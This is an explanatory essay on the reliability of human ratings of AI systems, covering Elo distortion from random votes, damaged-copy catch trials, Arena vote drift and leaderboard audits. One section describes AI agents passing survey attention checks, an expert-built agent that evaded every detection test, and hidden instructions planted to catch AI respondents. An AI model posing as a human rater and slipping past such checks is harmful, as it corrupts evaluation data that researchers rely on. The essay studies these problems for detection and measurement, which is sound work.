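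Random votes shrink the rating gaps in such a table. Suppose A's true lead over B is 400 Elo points, so A should win 91% of the votes. If 10% of votes are coin flips, A wins 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.909 = 86.8%, which corresponds to a lead of only 327 points.

| True gap | True win rate | Win rate with 10% random votes | Apparent gap with 10% random votes | Apparent gap with 20% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
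| 100 | 64% | 63% | 90 | 79 |
| 200 | 76% | 73% | 176 | 154 |
| 400 | 91% | 87% | 327 | 272 |
| 800 | 99% | 94% | 481 | 367 |

When a tenth of the votes are random, small gaps shrink by about a tenth and large gaps by a much larger fraction. Even a very weak system wins half of the random votes, so it wins at least 5% of its contests and can never appear more than about 510 points behind. The ranking stays the same as long as voters guess equally often about every system.

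These figures are for direct contests between two systems. A league table also infers gaps from contests with other systems, and random votes shrink those inferred gaps less. If A and B are 400 points apart, with other systems at every 100 points between them, each 100-point step shrinks to about 90. The four steps then add up to 358 points, while direct contests between A and B give a gap of 327. The table has only one score for each system, so it cannot match both gaps.

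Such mismatches have causes other than random voting, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much of it occurs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. In a related comparison, the larger of two Llama 3 models won 64.7% of their direct contests, excluding ties, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ. Random voting is a poor explanation because it should also affect votes between unrelated models, whose direct and indirect results agreed almost perfectly.

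### Checks that separate guessing from credulity

A single baseline's score can't show both how many raters are fooled by its answers and how many choose at random, so an experimenter needs a second measurement. The easiest is to show raters some pairs twice, with the answers in swapped positions. Raters who were fooled will choose the same answer again, while those choosing at random will often contradict themselves.

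Suppose 20% of verdicts are coin flips, scattered at random, and raters never change a considered verdict. When raters judge a pair twice, both verdicts will be considered 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and these will match. The other 36% will match half the time, so raters will reverse themselves on 18% of the repeated pairs. An experimenter who observes 18% reversals can work backwards to get L = 20%. If the weak baseline has won 23% of its contests, e must then be 17%, as in the second row of the first table.

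Raters sometimes change a considered verdict, especially when the answers are of similar quality, and this inflates the estimate of guessing. Raters who remember their first verdict lower it. It is worth checking each rater separately, because the overall reversal rate doesn't show whether everyone guesses occasionally or a few people guess all the time. If one rater in five flips a coin for every pair and the rest never do, only 10% of the pairs will show a reversal. Judges in a Turing test can't hold the same conversation twice, but they could reread a stored one.

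*Identical pairs*, with the same answer on both sides, test for position bias. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* notes that in perception experiments, two identical stimuli should produce results at chance level. If raters choose the left-hand answer 60% of the time, they favor that side. But a 50% result doesn't show whether raters are paying attention, since careful raters and those who choose at random will both split evenly. Allowing ties makes the test more useful, because careful raters will call a tie and those who choose at random often won't.

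Position bias also shows up in the contests with the weak baseline, without collecting extra votes. If a baseline wins 23% of its contests overall, but 40% when it is on the left and 6% when it is on the right, most of its votes come from raters who favour the left rather than from raters who prefer the baseline's answers.

Questions with known answers measure raters' accuracy directly, and they are most informative when they range from trivial to hard. Errors on the trivial questions come almost entirely from lapses. If raters make 5% errors on those and 25% on harder ones, the model gives L = 10% and an error rate of 22% in considered verdicts on the harder questions. This calculation again assumes that raters guess equally often on trivial and harder questions. The method works only where one answer is demonstrably better, so it can't be used for questions such as which of two poems is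 nicer.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers often treat high agreement between their raters as reassurance, but the agreement rate only sets a minimum for how often raters are wrong. When two raters disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, so 30% disagreement means that at least 15% of the verdicts are mistaken. The true error rate can be higher, even when agreement is high, because raters can agree on a mistake.

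In the three-party Turing test, for example, two verdicts drawn at random from ELIZA's games would agree 64% of the time about whether the machine or the person was human. For GPT-4.5 with its persona, the figure is 60%. Yet the judges were right in 77% of ELIZA's games and 27% of GPT-4.5's. They agreed about GPT-4.5 largely because they shared a wrong idea of how a person writes.

Raters of chatbot answers can all make the same mistake. For example, if they are told to reward detail, they will tend to agree that the longer answer is better, even when the extra detail is false. Hiring more raters and giving them clearer instructions may then increase agreement without improving accuracy.

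## Can degraded copies of a system identify unreliable raters?

Raters in machine translation used to agree too little for their agreement to be mistaken for accuracy. At the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition between translation systems, people ranked rival translations of the same sentence. Between 2011 and 2014, their agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who saw the same item twice agreed only moderately with themselves (0.41 to 0.58). Many raters were also competitors, and they slightly favoured their own systems.

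Some crowd workers click through tasks without reading. In *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (2015), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues hid damaged translations among the real ones to identify these workers. In their method, *direct assessment*, raters score one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. If a rater doesn't score the damaged translations clearly lower, the researchers discard all of that rater's scores.

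### Damaged translations and captions

Each direct assessment task contains 100 items: 70 translations by the competing systems, damaged copies of ten of them, repeats of another ten, and ten translations by humans. At least 40 other items separate an original from its copy. Raters judging meaning compare each item with a human translation, so they don't need to know the source language. Their damaged copies are missing a run of words, such as four words from a sentence of nine to fifteen. Damaged copies for raters judging fluency instead repeat two of the sentence's words elsewhere in the sentence.

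Even careful raters don't always give the same item the same score. The researchers therefore check whether damage lowers a rater's scores by more than the scores vary between repeats. They use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks two sets of numbers together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. To pass, a rater needs a p-value below 0.05, meaning that random scores would produce a difference this clear less than 5% of the time.

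When Graham and colleagues re-ran part of the 2012 competition, only 94 of the 319 people who judged the meaning of Spanish-to-English translations passed the filter, as did 54 of the 102 who judged fluency. Those who passed ranked the systems much as the original evaluation had. With equal numbers of judgments, their scores separated 70% of system pairs at the 5% significance level, compared with 20% for the original rankings. The new method also changed the scale, the presentation and the choice of raters, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the filter.

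Graham, Awad and Smeaton (2017), in *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment*, applied the method to one-sentence descriptions of six-second videos. They replaced a sequence of words in a human-written caption with an equally long sequence from another video's caption. Because the inserted words are fluent, a rater has to read the whole caption to notice them. Of 90 workers, 72 passed this check. When the researchers repeated the evaluation, the five systems' average scores correlated at 0.997 with those from the first run. Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *QAScore*, used similar damage for computer-generated questions and obtained a correlation of 0.955.

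### The damaged chatbot

A live conversation is harder to degrade because there is no existing text to copy and damage. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) built a deliberately damaged chatbot instead. They rejected the common alternative of including one excellent item and dropping raters who score it low, because raters can pass by giving everything a high score, which in their experience many crowd workers try to do.

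The researchers compared ten chatbots: five types of model, each with and without a persona (about five sentences describing an invented personality). Each worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, held five conversations with real chatbots and one with the damaged chatbot, in random order and without labels. In the main experiment, workers chose the topics. After typing at least ten messages in a conversation, they rated it using seven sliders to show how much they agreed with statements such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting".

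The damaged chatbot ignores what the user typed and picks a random reply from the training dialogues. It then replaces a run of words in that reply with words from a different dialogue. The number of words replaced depends on the length of the reply.

| Words in the reply | Words replaced |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 3 |
| 9–15 | 4 |
| 16–29 | 5 |
| 30 or more | One fifth, rounded down |

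In replies of three words or more, the first and last words stay in place. Suppose the chatbot picks "I love hiking in the mountains with my two dogs". This has ten words, so the rule replaces four consecutive words. If those are "in the mountains with" and another dialogue supplies "started a new job", the user reads "I love hiking started a new job my two dogs", whatever the question was. In the study, one user asked how the chatbot was and got the answer "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job."

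One task produces 35 ratings of real chatbots and seven of the damaged one. Ji and colleagues kept a worker's ratings only if those for the damaged chatbot were significantly lower, again at p < 0.05. In the first run, 76 of 249 workers failed (30.5%). In an identical second run, 44% of 248 failed. Chance would not easily explain so large a change, so the share of failures seems to depend heavily on who signs up. In a third run, which gave workers a topic, 31% failed.

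The test is easier to pass by luck than its threshold suggests. No more than about one in twenty workers who set every slider at random should pass. But with a rank-sum test, a worker who gives each conversation one arbitrary mark and sets all seven sliders to match passes whenever the damaged chatbot happens to come last or second-last of the six, a one in three chance. The test treats the seven ratings as independent evidence when they all come from one arbitrary choice.

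The ten chatbots' overall scores had a correlation of 0.969 between the first two runs, but much of this comes from the gap between six fairly good chatbots and four poor ones. The correlation for the six better ones alone, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.82. The same model scored highest in both runs, and personas generally didn't help. The two runs differed on whether one chatbot was significantly better than another in 18% of pairs.

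Ji and colleagues do not report how the chatbots would have ranked if the workers who failed the check had been included, so the filter's effect on the ranking is unknown. Random ratings would mostly have brought the chatbots' average scores closer together. The order could have stayed the same, but each chatbot's place in it would have been less certain.

### Strict and lenient raters

The filter compares each rater's scores only with that rater's other scores, which allows for differences in strictness. A strict rater might give intact sentences about 40 and damaged ones about 15, while a lenient rater gives them 90 and 65. A rule that damaged sentences must score below 50 would reject the lenient rater, even though both raters scored the damaged sentences 25 points lower. Raters don't need to agree with each other or with an expert to pass. A rater so lenient that they give every sentence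 100 will still fail.

Strictness can also distort the final ranking if some systems happen to get harsher raters than others. Direct assessment deals with this by *standardising* the scores, which means converting each one into its distance from that rater's own average:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores spread. Suppose a strict rater averages 30 with a standard deviation of 10 and gives chatbot A 45. A lenient rater averages 70 with a standard deviation of 20 and gives chatbot B 80. B has the higher raw score, but A did better relative to its rater's usual scores. A's z is 1.5, meaning it scored 1.5 standard deviations above its rater's average, while B's z is 0.5.

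This made little difference in the chatbot study, where raw scores correlated at 0.959 between runs. It matters more when raters see very different mixes of systems. Graham and colleagues avoided most of the problem by giving every rater roughly equal numbers of translations from each system.

Standardising also discards information about absolute quality. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, give an example from the 2017 competition, where two versions of a baseline system appeared in different groups of translations. The version trained with less computer memory should have been worse. Its raw score was only slightly higher, possibly by chance, but its standardised score was significantly higher. A rater's average z is always zero, however good or bad the translations are, so a system looks better among weak competitors.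 For the same reason, a frozen reference would appear to decline as the systems around it improved, even if raters judged it exactly as before.

### Who fails the check?

An ideal filter would remove only raters who aren't paying attention. But raters may also fail the check because they know the language poorly, have unusual tastes, or are unlucky.

Bad luck is common with only ten damaged copies per task. Consider a simplified test that counts how often a rater scores the damaged copy below the original. To pass at the 5% level, a rater must do so at least nine times out of ten. Someone who notices the damage 80% of the time, and so is clearly paying attention, will pass only 38% of the time. With 40 pairs, the same person would pass about 99% of the time. (The Wilcoxon test also uses the size of the differences, so it is usually somewhat more sensitive than this.)

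Mathur and colleagues confirmed the problem in data from the 2016 competition. They measured how closely each worker's scores correlated with the average scores of the workers who had passed the filter. The filter let in very few inaccurate workers, but it also rejected about a third of the accurate ones (those with a correlation above 0.6). Because these rejected workers agreed with those who passed, carelessness or unusual taste probably doesn't explain why they failed.

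About two thirds of the 256 workers who scored Turkish-to-English translations failed the filter, which was poor at separating good workers from bad. Instead of filtering, Mathur and colleagues kept everyone and used a statistical model to estimate each worker's precision, giving more weight to the more precise. With five workers per translation, the weighted scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of at least fifteen approved workers, compared with 0.65 for simple averages of standardised scores. But the model greatly overrated one worker who gave zero to every translation in one task and mostly 100s in another.

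Graham and colleagues acknowledged that people could fail in good faith, and refused payment only to workers who were almost certainly cheating. In the Spanish-to-English test of meaning, they paid for 410 of the 543 completed tasks but used only 192, so they discarded the scores from 40% of all tasks despite paying for them. They suggested that some of these workers may have lacked the necessary literacy. The psychologist Leib Litman has found a similar group in online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports his finding that apparent bots were often people abroad with little English who were trying to earn money. Excluding such people from a test of English fluency is reasonable, but their failure isn't evidence of laziness.

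The evidence from the chatbot study is mixed. Workers who failed typed less, with a median of 48 words per conversation against 63 for those who passed, which suggests less effort, but they took slightly longer in all three runs. Pairs of failed workers showed almost random agreement about the chatbots, while the correlation between pairs who passed was most often 0.6 to 0.7. The low agreement among failed workers rules out a large group with the same unusual taste, since its members would have agreed with one another, but it doesn't rule out many people with different unusual tastes.

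Few people probably like scrambled sentences, so the chatbot check is unlikely to exclude many raters for their preferences alone. The damage done by deleting words is more ambiguous. If a deletion removes "on Tuesday" from a long sentence, one rater may think the meaning is almost intact and another may think it is badly damaged. A rater may also fail the check because the original translation was already too poor for the deletion to make it much worse.

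Repeated items, which can help distinguish fooled raters from guessing ones, could also help distinguish raters with unusual tastes from careless ones. Direct assessment includes repeats but checks only whether a worker's scores shift significantly between the first and second showing. Random scores can pass this check because they don't shift in any consistent direction. In the 2015 study, it excluded only two of the workers who had passed the damage check. Correlating each worker's two sets of scores would be more informative.

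### Does spotting scrambled words predict spotting subtle errors?

None of these studies tested whether people who notice scrambled words also notice a wrong date or a missing "not", and there is some reason to doubt it. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) cites research by Castilho and colleagues, who found crowd workers worse than professional translators at detecting subtle errors. It also cites evidence that quality checks make crowd workers more consistent. Both findings can be true, since raters who miss the same subtle errors will still agree with each other.

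A damaged copy works as a catch trial, so it reveals raters' lapses in attention but little about their subtler mistakes. It worked well enough in 2015 because the translation systems made many plain errors, and the approved crowd workers could rank the systems much as the competition's own raters had. Current language models rarely produce garbled sentences, so most of the errors that separate them don't resemble this damage.

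An experimenter could vary the damage by scrambling one copy, reversing a claim in another and changing a single number in a third, then report how many raters noticed each. Audio researchers similarly include recordings with different levels of degradation in listening tests. Missing a subtle error should not automatically exclude a rater. If 70% of otherwise careful raters miss a changed number, the evaluation needs better raters or more time for checking, and removing that 70% would hide the problem.

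### Raters who use AI, and AI that poses as a rater

Since direct assessment was developed, language models have become able to do the raters' job. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks were designed to catch inattention and misunderstanding, not deliberate evasion. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI respondent based on OpenAI's o4-mini on twenty standard attention checks. It made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

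Westwood did not test it on direct assessment, but some of the checks required reading comprehension and reasoning, which are harder than noticing that a sentence is scrambled. A check that any language model can pass still catches people who click at random, but passing it no longer shows that a person has read anything.

Such a filter can make the problem worse. Suppose 20% of an evaluation's raters are AI agents, which always pass, and the other 80% are people, of whom 30% pass, as in the Spanish-to-English test of meaning. The filter then leaves 24 people for every 20 AI agents, so the agents' share of the raters rises from 20% to 45%. Repeating the study wouldn't expose them either. If the same model supplied many of the ratings both times, the two runs would agree very well, but the scores would partly measure that model's preferences.

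How often this happens is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he conflated three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate unaided inside a survey company's panel. The last must also keep up a credible account history and avoid the company's other checks, which Westwood didn't test. (One of these critics works for Prolific, the recruitment platform, and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply.)

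Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's detection tool. The tool flagged text as probably not written by a human in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates with a broader set of tests. The researchers first checked twelve tests by trying them on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others caught more than 16% of the real people, so a high failure rate on those would have been meaningless. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that had only simple instructions. These tests included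 a check for unusual typing patterns and hidden instructions that an AI reads but a person can't see.

The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The five tests flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific, not significantly more than among the people tested in person. They flagged 41% of the Mechanical Turk sample, though some of those respondents may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The translation, caption and chatbot studies all recruited their raters from Mechanical Turk. Their data predate today's AI agents, but anyone who repeated the studies there with the original checks could no longer assume that the raters who passed were human.

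These respondents also changed the survey's results. On average, the Mechanical Turk sample considered it significantly more acceptable to complete surveys with AI than the people tested in person did. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the difference was no longer significant.

An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that was never flagged. However, it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment, so it is unprofitable for now. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that nobody can prepare for them.

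People who consult a chatbot and then enter the ratings themselves are harder to detect, and the researchers warn that their tests may miss them. The practice is common in surveys. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Moving a slider takes less effort than writing an answer, so fewer raters may ask for help. Those who do will pass the damaged-copy check by relying on the chatbot's judgment, and their typing will look human because they enter the ratings themselves.

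## How reliable are the votes on public chatbot arenas?

Chatbot Arena doesn't pay its raters, so it can't screen them with a paid task as the translation and chatbot studies did. Anyone can visit the website, type a question and read answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for answer A, answer B, a tie or "both are bad". The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. It also has modes in which visitors choose the models themselves, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing don't affect the rankings.

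The site began as a Berkeley research project in 2023, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. In mid-2026 the company announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million visitors a month. It earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks. It has separate rankings for tasks such as coding, web search and making images. Its newest rankings, for AI agents, also use signs of success or failure in people's working sessions, but the main text ranking still depends on blind votes.

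Arena keeps changing how it gathers votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into blind comparisons, and since May it has counted the votes from them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

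### How many votes are careless?

Visitors come to use the chatbots for free and get no reward for voting carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how much careless votes could distort the ranking. They took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. When they randomised 10%, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st. The third model they tested, Llama-2-7b-chat, stayed in 21st place.

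These movements look like noise. Llama-2-13b-chat dropped two places when 5% of the votes were random, then gained five when 10% were. Evenly spread random votes favour no model, so a model changes places only by chance, depending on which votes the experimenters replace. Chance matters a lot in a dataset this small, where the average model appears in about 1,700 votes. On a rough calculation that ignores ties, randomising a tenth of those would typically move a model's score by about 4 Elo points. The score already had a standard error of about 8 points because there were so few votes. Arena now shows a *rank spread* beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst places compatible with the confidence intervals it reports. Given such a spread, a five-place move is less striking in the middle of the table, where scores are close together.

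The harder problem is that nobody knew the real share of careless votes. Zhao and colleagues picked 10% as an illustration and had no way to estimate the true figure. (They also simulated votes cast deliberately to promote a model, which did more damage than random ones.)

A voter who disagrees with everyone else may have read both answers closely and wanted something different, so disagreement doesn't identify careless voters. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates, who had unlimited time and cared about the work, to rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

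Zhao and colleagues suggested comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings, since people who disagree about individual answers often agree about which systems are better. This requires knowing which votes came from the same person. Some public Arena data lack that information, including the votes analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026).

Arena itself can group votes by user. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, whose votes it described as arbitrary. The announcement did not include the number of votes affected. In January 2026 Arena also began applying its data filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. That is reassuring about the order of the models, but it is weak evidence about the number of careless votes.

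Smaller arenas have tried other precautions. The arena behind *SlopBench* (2026) asks visitors to pick the sloppier of two texts. It checks that they are human and makes them wait for a minimum reading time before they vote. The wait prevents instant clicks, but visitors can still guess once it is over.

### What a planted model would show

Arena could put an upper bound on the share of careless votes by secretly entering a program that answers every question with the same irrelevant paragraph. The calculation is the same as for ELIZA, adapted to four buttons. A tie or a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side. If the program appears equally often on the left and the right, a careless vote adds half a win to its total on average, whichever button the voter presses. The share of careless votes is therefore at most twice the program's win rate.

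Suppose the program plays 10,000 contests against good models, where 1,000 of the votes are careless and spread evenly over the four buttons, and the rest go to the real answer. The program gets 250 wins and 500 half-wins, a score of 5%. Doubling the score gives an upper limit on the share of careless votes, which here equals the true share of 10%. If 400 of the attentive voters instead find the real answer unacceptable and press "both are bad", the score rises to 7% and the limit to 14%, although no more votes are careless. The limit is tightest when the real model is strong and the question is easy.

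Such a test would need few votes. Arena collects at least 1,000 before it lists any model. With that many, a score of 5% for the weak baseline would put the careless share at no more than about 13%, even allowing for sampling error. The drawback is that 1,000 visitors would each get one useless answer. As with any easy catch trial, the result would apply only to contests with an obvious loser.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), covers publicly available models and unreleased models that developers submit for testing, but has no category for deliberately weak baselines. Some early models were weak enough to serve as baselines unintentionally. The small open models dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b each appeared in more than 2,600 contests in the spring and summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was also on the site. Anyone could use the public log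 to count how often either model beat GPT-4, although the result would apply only to the voters of 2023.

Contests between more evenly matched models are almost useless for limiting how many votes could be careless. The smaller of the two Llama 3 models that Bakshi and colleagues compared won 35.3% of the decisive votes, so up to 71% of those votes could have been guesses. Even the gap between generations of models is too small. The average contestant of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average contestant of May 2023, so up to 44% of votes could still be careless.

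### When the models stay the same and the votes change

Careless voting makes the results less reliable at any one time, and changes in voters' standards distort comparisons between years. Users have often complained that ChatGPT and its rivals are getting worse. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, but users' standards may also have risen. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026), Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu used old Arena votes to separate the two explanations.

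The analysis started with 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and kept only those comparing two frozen models. Frozen models were either dated versions that the developer had promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, or open models whose files anyone can download. The analysis excluded models listed under names that could point to a changing version, such as gemini-pro. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

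The researchers describe each verdict with an *acceptance threshold*. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise prefers the better answer. (This simple version leaves out ties.) Suppose a voter thinks answer A deserves 6 out of 10 and answer B deserves 4. With a threshold of 5, the voter chooses A. With a threshold of 7, the voter rejects both, even though A is still better than B.

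Even if the two models stay the same, "both are bad" votes can become more common because voters raise their threshold, or because they read more closely and notice more faults, which lowers q. The answers may also get worse, because people ask harder questions or the site runs the models differently. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if they raise their threshold or read more closely, but the votes alone are not enough to tell which of these two changes occurred.

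For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. A simpler comparison used the fourteen pairs that voters had judged at least fifty times in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

### Could something other than the voters explain it?

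Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes to rule out other causes. The table gives some of the results.

| Votes analysed | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the content of the prompt and the length of the chat | 1.57 |
| Easy single questions in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
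| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods when the voting page did not change | 1.03 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A frozen model can still behave differently if the site changes its background instructions or lowers its length limit. Because such changes often alter how much a model writes, a separate analysis covered eight models whose answers had kept a steady length. The rise was smaller for these models but still clear.

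The public code history of Arena's voting page contains 56 changes, eleven of them large. If a redesign had made the "both are bad" button more tempting, the button's share of votes should have jumped on that date. The average shift at a large change was 1.6 percentage points up or down, the same as on dates when nothing had changed.

The case is weakest on prompts, because the log does not contain their text. Chen and colleagues relied instead on the prompts' language, length, and tags for features such as complexity, assigned by a language model. People could have asked subtly harder questions without changing any of these measures. They calculated that unmeasured features of the prompts would have to be 36 times as closely tied to the passing of time as the measured ones to explain away the rise. That number assumes that even a perfect description of the prompts would account for only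 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it could account for 10%, the number falls to 2.7. Following identical prompts over time would be the best test. For prompts that recurred often, the monthly rise was 1.61 points, but there were so few votes that the true rise could have been zero.

The mix of voters might also have changed, with forgiving enthusiasts in 2023 and sceptics later. If this were the whole explanation, individual voters would not have become harsher. But the 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month rejected both answers more and more often. A smaller group judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, and they too were harsher the second time. (The log identifies voters by their internet address, so a "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office.)

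Newcomers also seemed to arrive with higher standards, since people who joined later rejected the same pairs more often on their first vote than people who had joined earlier. They had no record of voting on Arena, so their standards may have come from using better AI elsewhere, though later arrivals may also have been a different kind of person. Voters were no harsher immediately after seeing an excellent model, so if better AI raises people's standards, it seems to do so gradually.

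The log isn't enough to prove that better AI was the cause. The average quality of the models on Arena rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would explain the data equally well. The log also ends in August 2024, so it has no data on whether standards kept rising at the same pace after that.

### Rankings and verdicts

Voters became harder to please in 2024, but their preferences between models hardly changed. The stronger model of a frozen pair won 66.5% of the decisive votes, and that share had a monthly trend of 0.00 points. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes on those pairs rose by about 14 points. Voters can pick the better of two answers by comparing them, but to judge whether either is acceptable they need a separate standard, which may change over time.

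The stronger model's steady 66.5% share also indicates that voters did not become much more careless during 2024, since more guessing would have moved the share towards 50%. The uncertainty in the estimate allows for a fall of up to 1.9 points over the year, which would happen if about 12% of the considered votes had turned into guesses, so a small increase in carelessness could have gone unnoticed.

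The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the first months of the log and never fully recovered. Few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models. Of the votes on frozen pairs, 92% date from 2024, so the evidence that rankings hold steady covers less than eight months.

Across the whole site, the two changes nearly cancelled out. The average model gained 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. Someone judging only by such votes would think that the models overall had not improved and that a single frozen model had deteriorated.

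### Correcting for the drift

A frozen reference model makes it possible to subtract the change in voters' standards. Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and the share of its contests that end in "both are bad" rises from 15% in January to 22% in June. If that share rose by 9 points in contests between frozen models over the same months, the chatbot did 2 points better than it would have without the update, despite the increase.

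Chen and colleagues tested this correction on eighteen frozen models that had plenty of votes. Before correction, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of them, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. A company watching any one of those seventeen would have concluded that the model was getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly drift using only contests between other frozen models and subtracted it. This cut the average rise to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. The correction works because the drift was largely the same for every model.

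Frozen models still receive new questions, so a stored set of questions and answers would be a stricter reference. Chen and colleagues also caution against removing all the drift. If people now need more from an AI, a model that no longer satisfies them has become less useful, even if its answers are the same. The researchers recommend reporting two scores, one against the fixed standard and one against the current standard.

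Arena now uses a related idea in its agent rankings. According to a company announcement of 18 November 2026, reprinted in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena anchors agent scores to a set of established models. A model's score therefore no longer drops just because its competitors improve, a problem that standardised scores had in machine translation. If Arena keeps collecting new sessions with the established models, the anchor should also cancel out any rise in users' standards that affects all models equally.

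### Retired models and old scores

A frozen model is useful as a reference only while people keep judging it, but most models leave the arena quickly. In the frozen-model study, half of the votes were on pairs of models that had been compared for about two months or less, and under 3% were on pairs that had been compared for at least six months.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million Arena contests and found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were more likely to disappear than proprietary ones. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models in the arena and felt that its own appeared too rarely.

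Retiring a model can distort the rankings because comparing models through shared opponents works only if the conditions stay similar. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% on the other. Early contests mostly used the task that favoured B, and later ones the task that favoured D. When all four models played throughout, D's later wins could offset its early losses. When D retired halfway, its early losses still counted, and the final table ranked D too low and B too high.

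A reliable ranking also requires the network of comparisons between models to stay connected. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues restricted which of seven models could be compared with each other, and four were ranked incorrectly.

Both simulations use invented win rates, so they show what can go wrong but don't measure the error in Arena's table. Bakshi and colleagues found a reassuringly close match between direct and indirect results for unrelated models. But their check needs pairs that have also been compared directly, so it can't cover a model that was retired in 2023 and one that was added in 2026.

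The audit also found large differences in how often models appeared. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google received up to 34% of the contests, about ten times the highest share for a developer such as the Allen Institute for AI. Arena says in its policy that it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. It also promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to mark retired models, and it now keeps a public list of them. Reweighting can correct for a model that appeared rarely, but a retired model still has no votes on the questions people began asking after it left.

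Singh and colleagues' best-known complaint was about private testing. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the lead-up to Llama 4's launch, and developers could publish the score of whichever version did best. If a company enters ten equally good versions, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky, so its published score will be too high. Arena still allows developers to test several versions, but since September 2025 it has labelled the score of a model tested this way "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release.

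## Do preference labellers reject answers that are fluent but wrong?

Companies also use people's choices between two answers to train chatbots, a practice called *preference labelling*. The choices of these raters, often called labellers, are first used to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores each answer by predicting how much raters would like it. The company then trains the chatbot on many prompts to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

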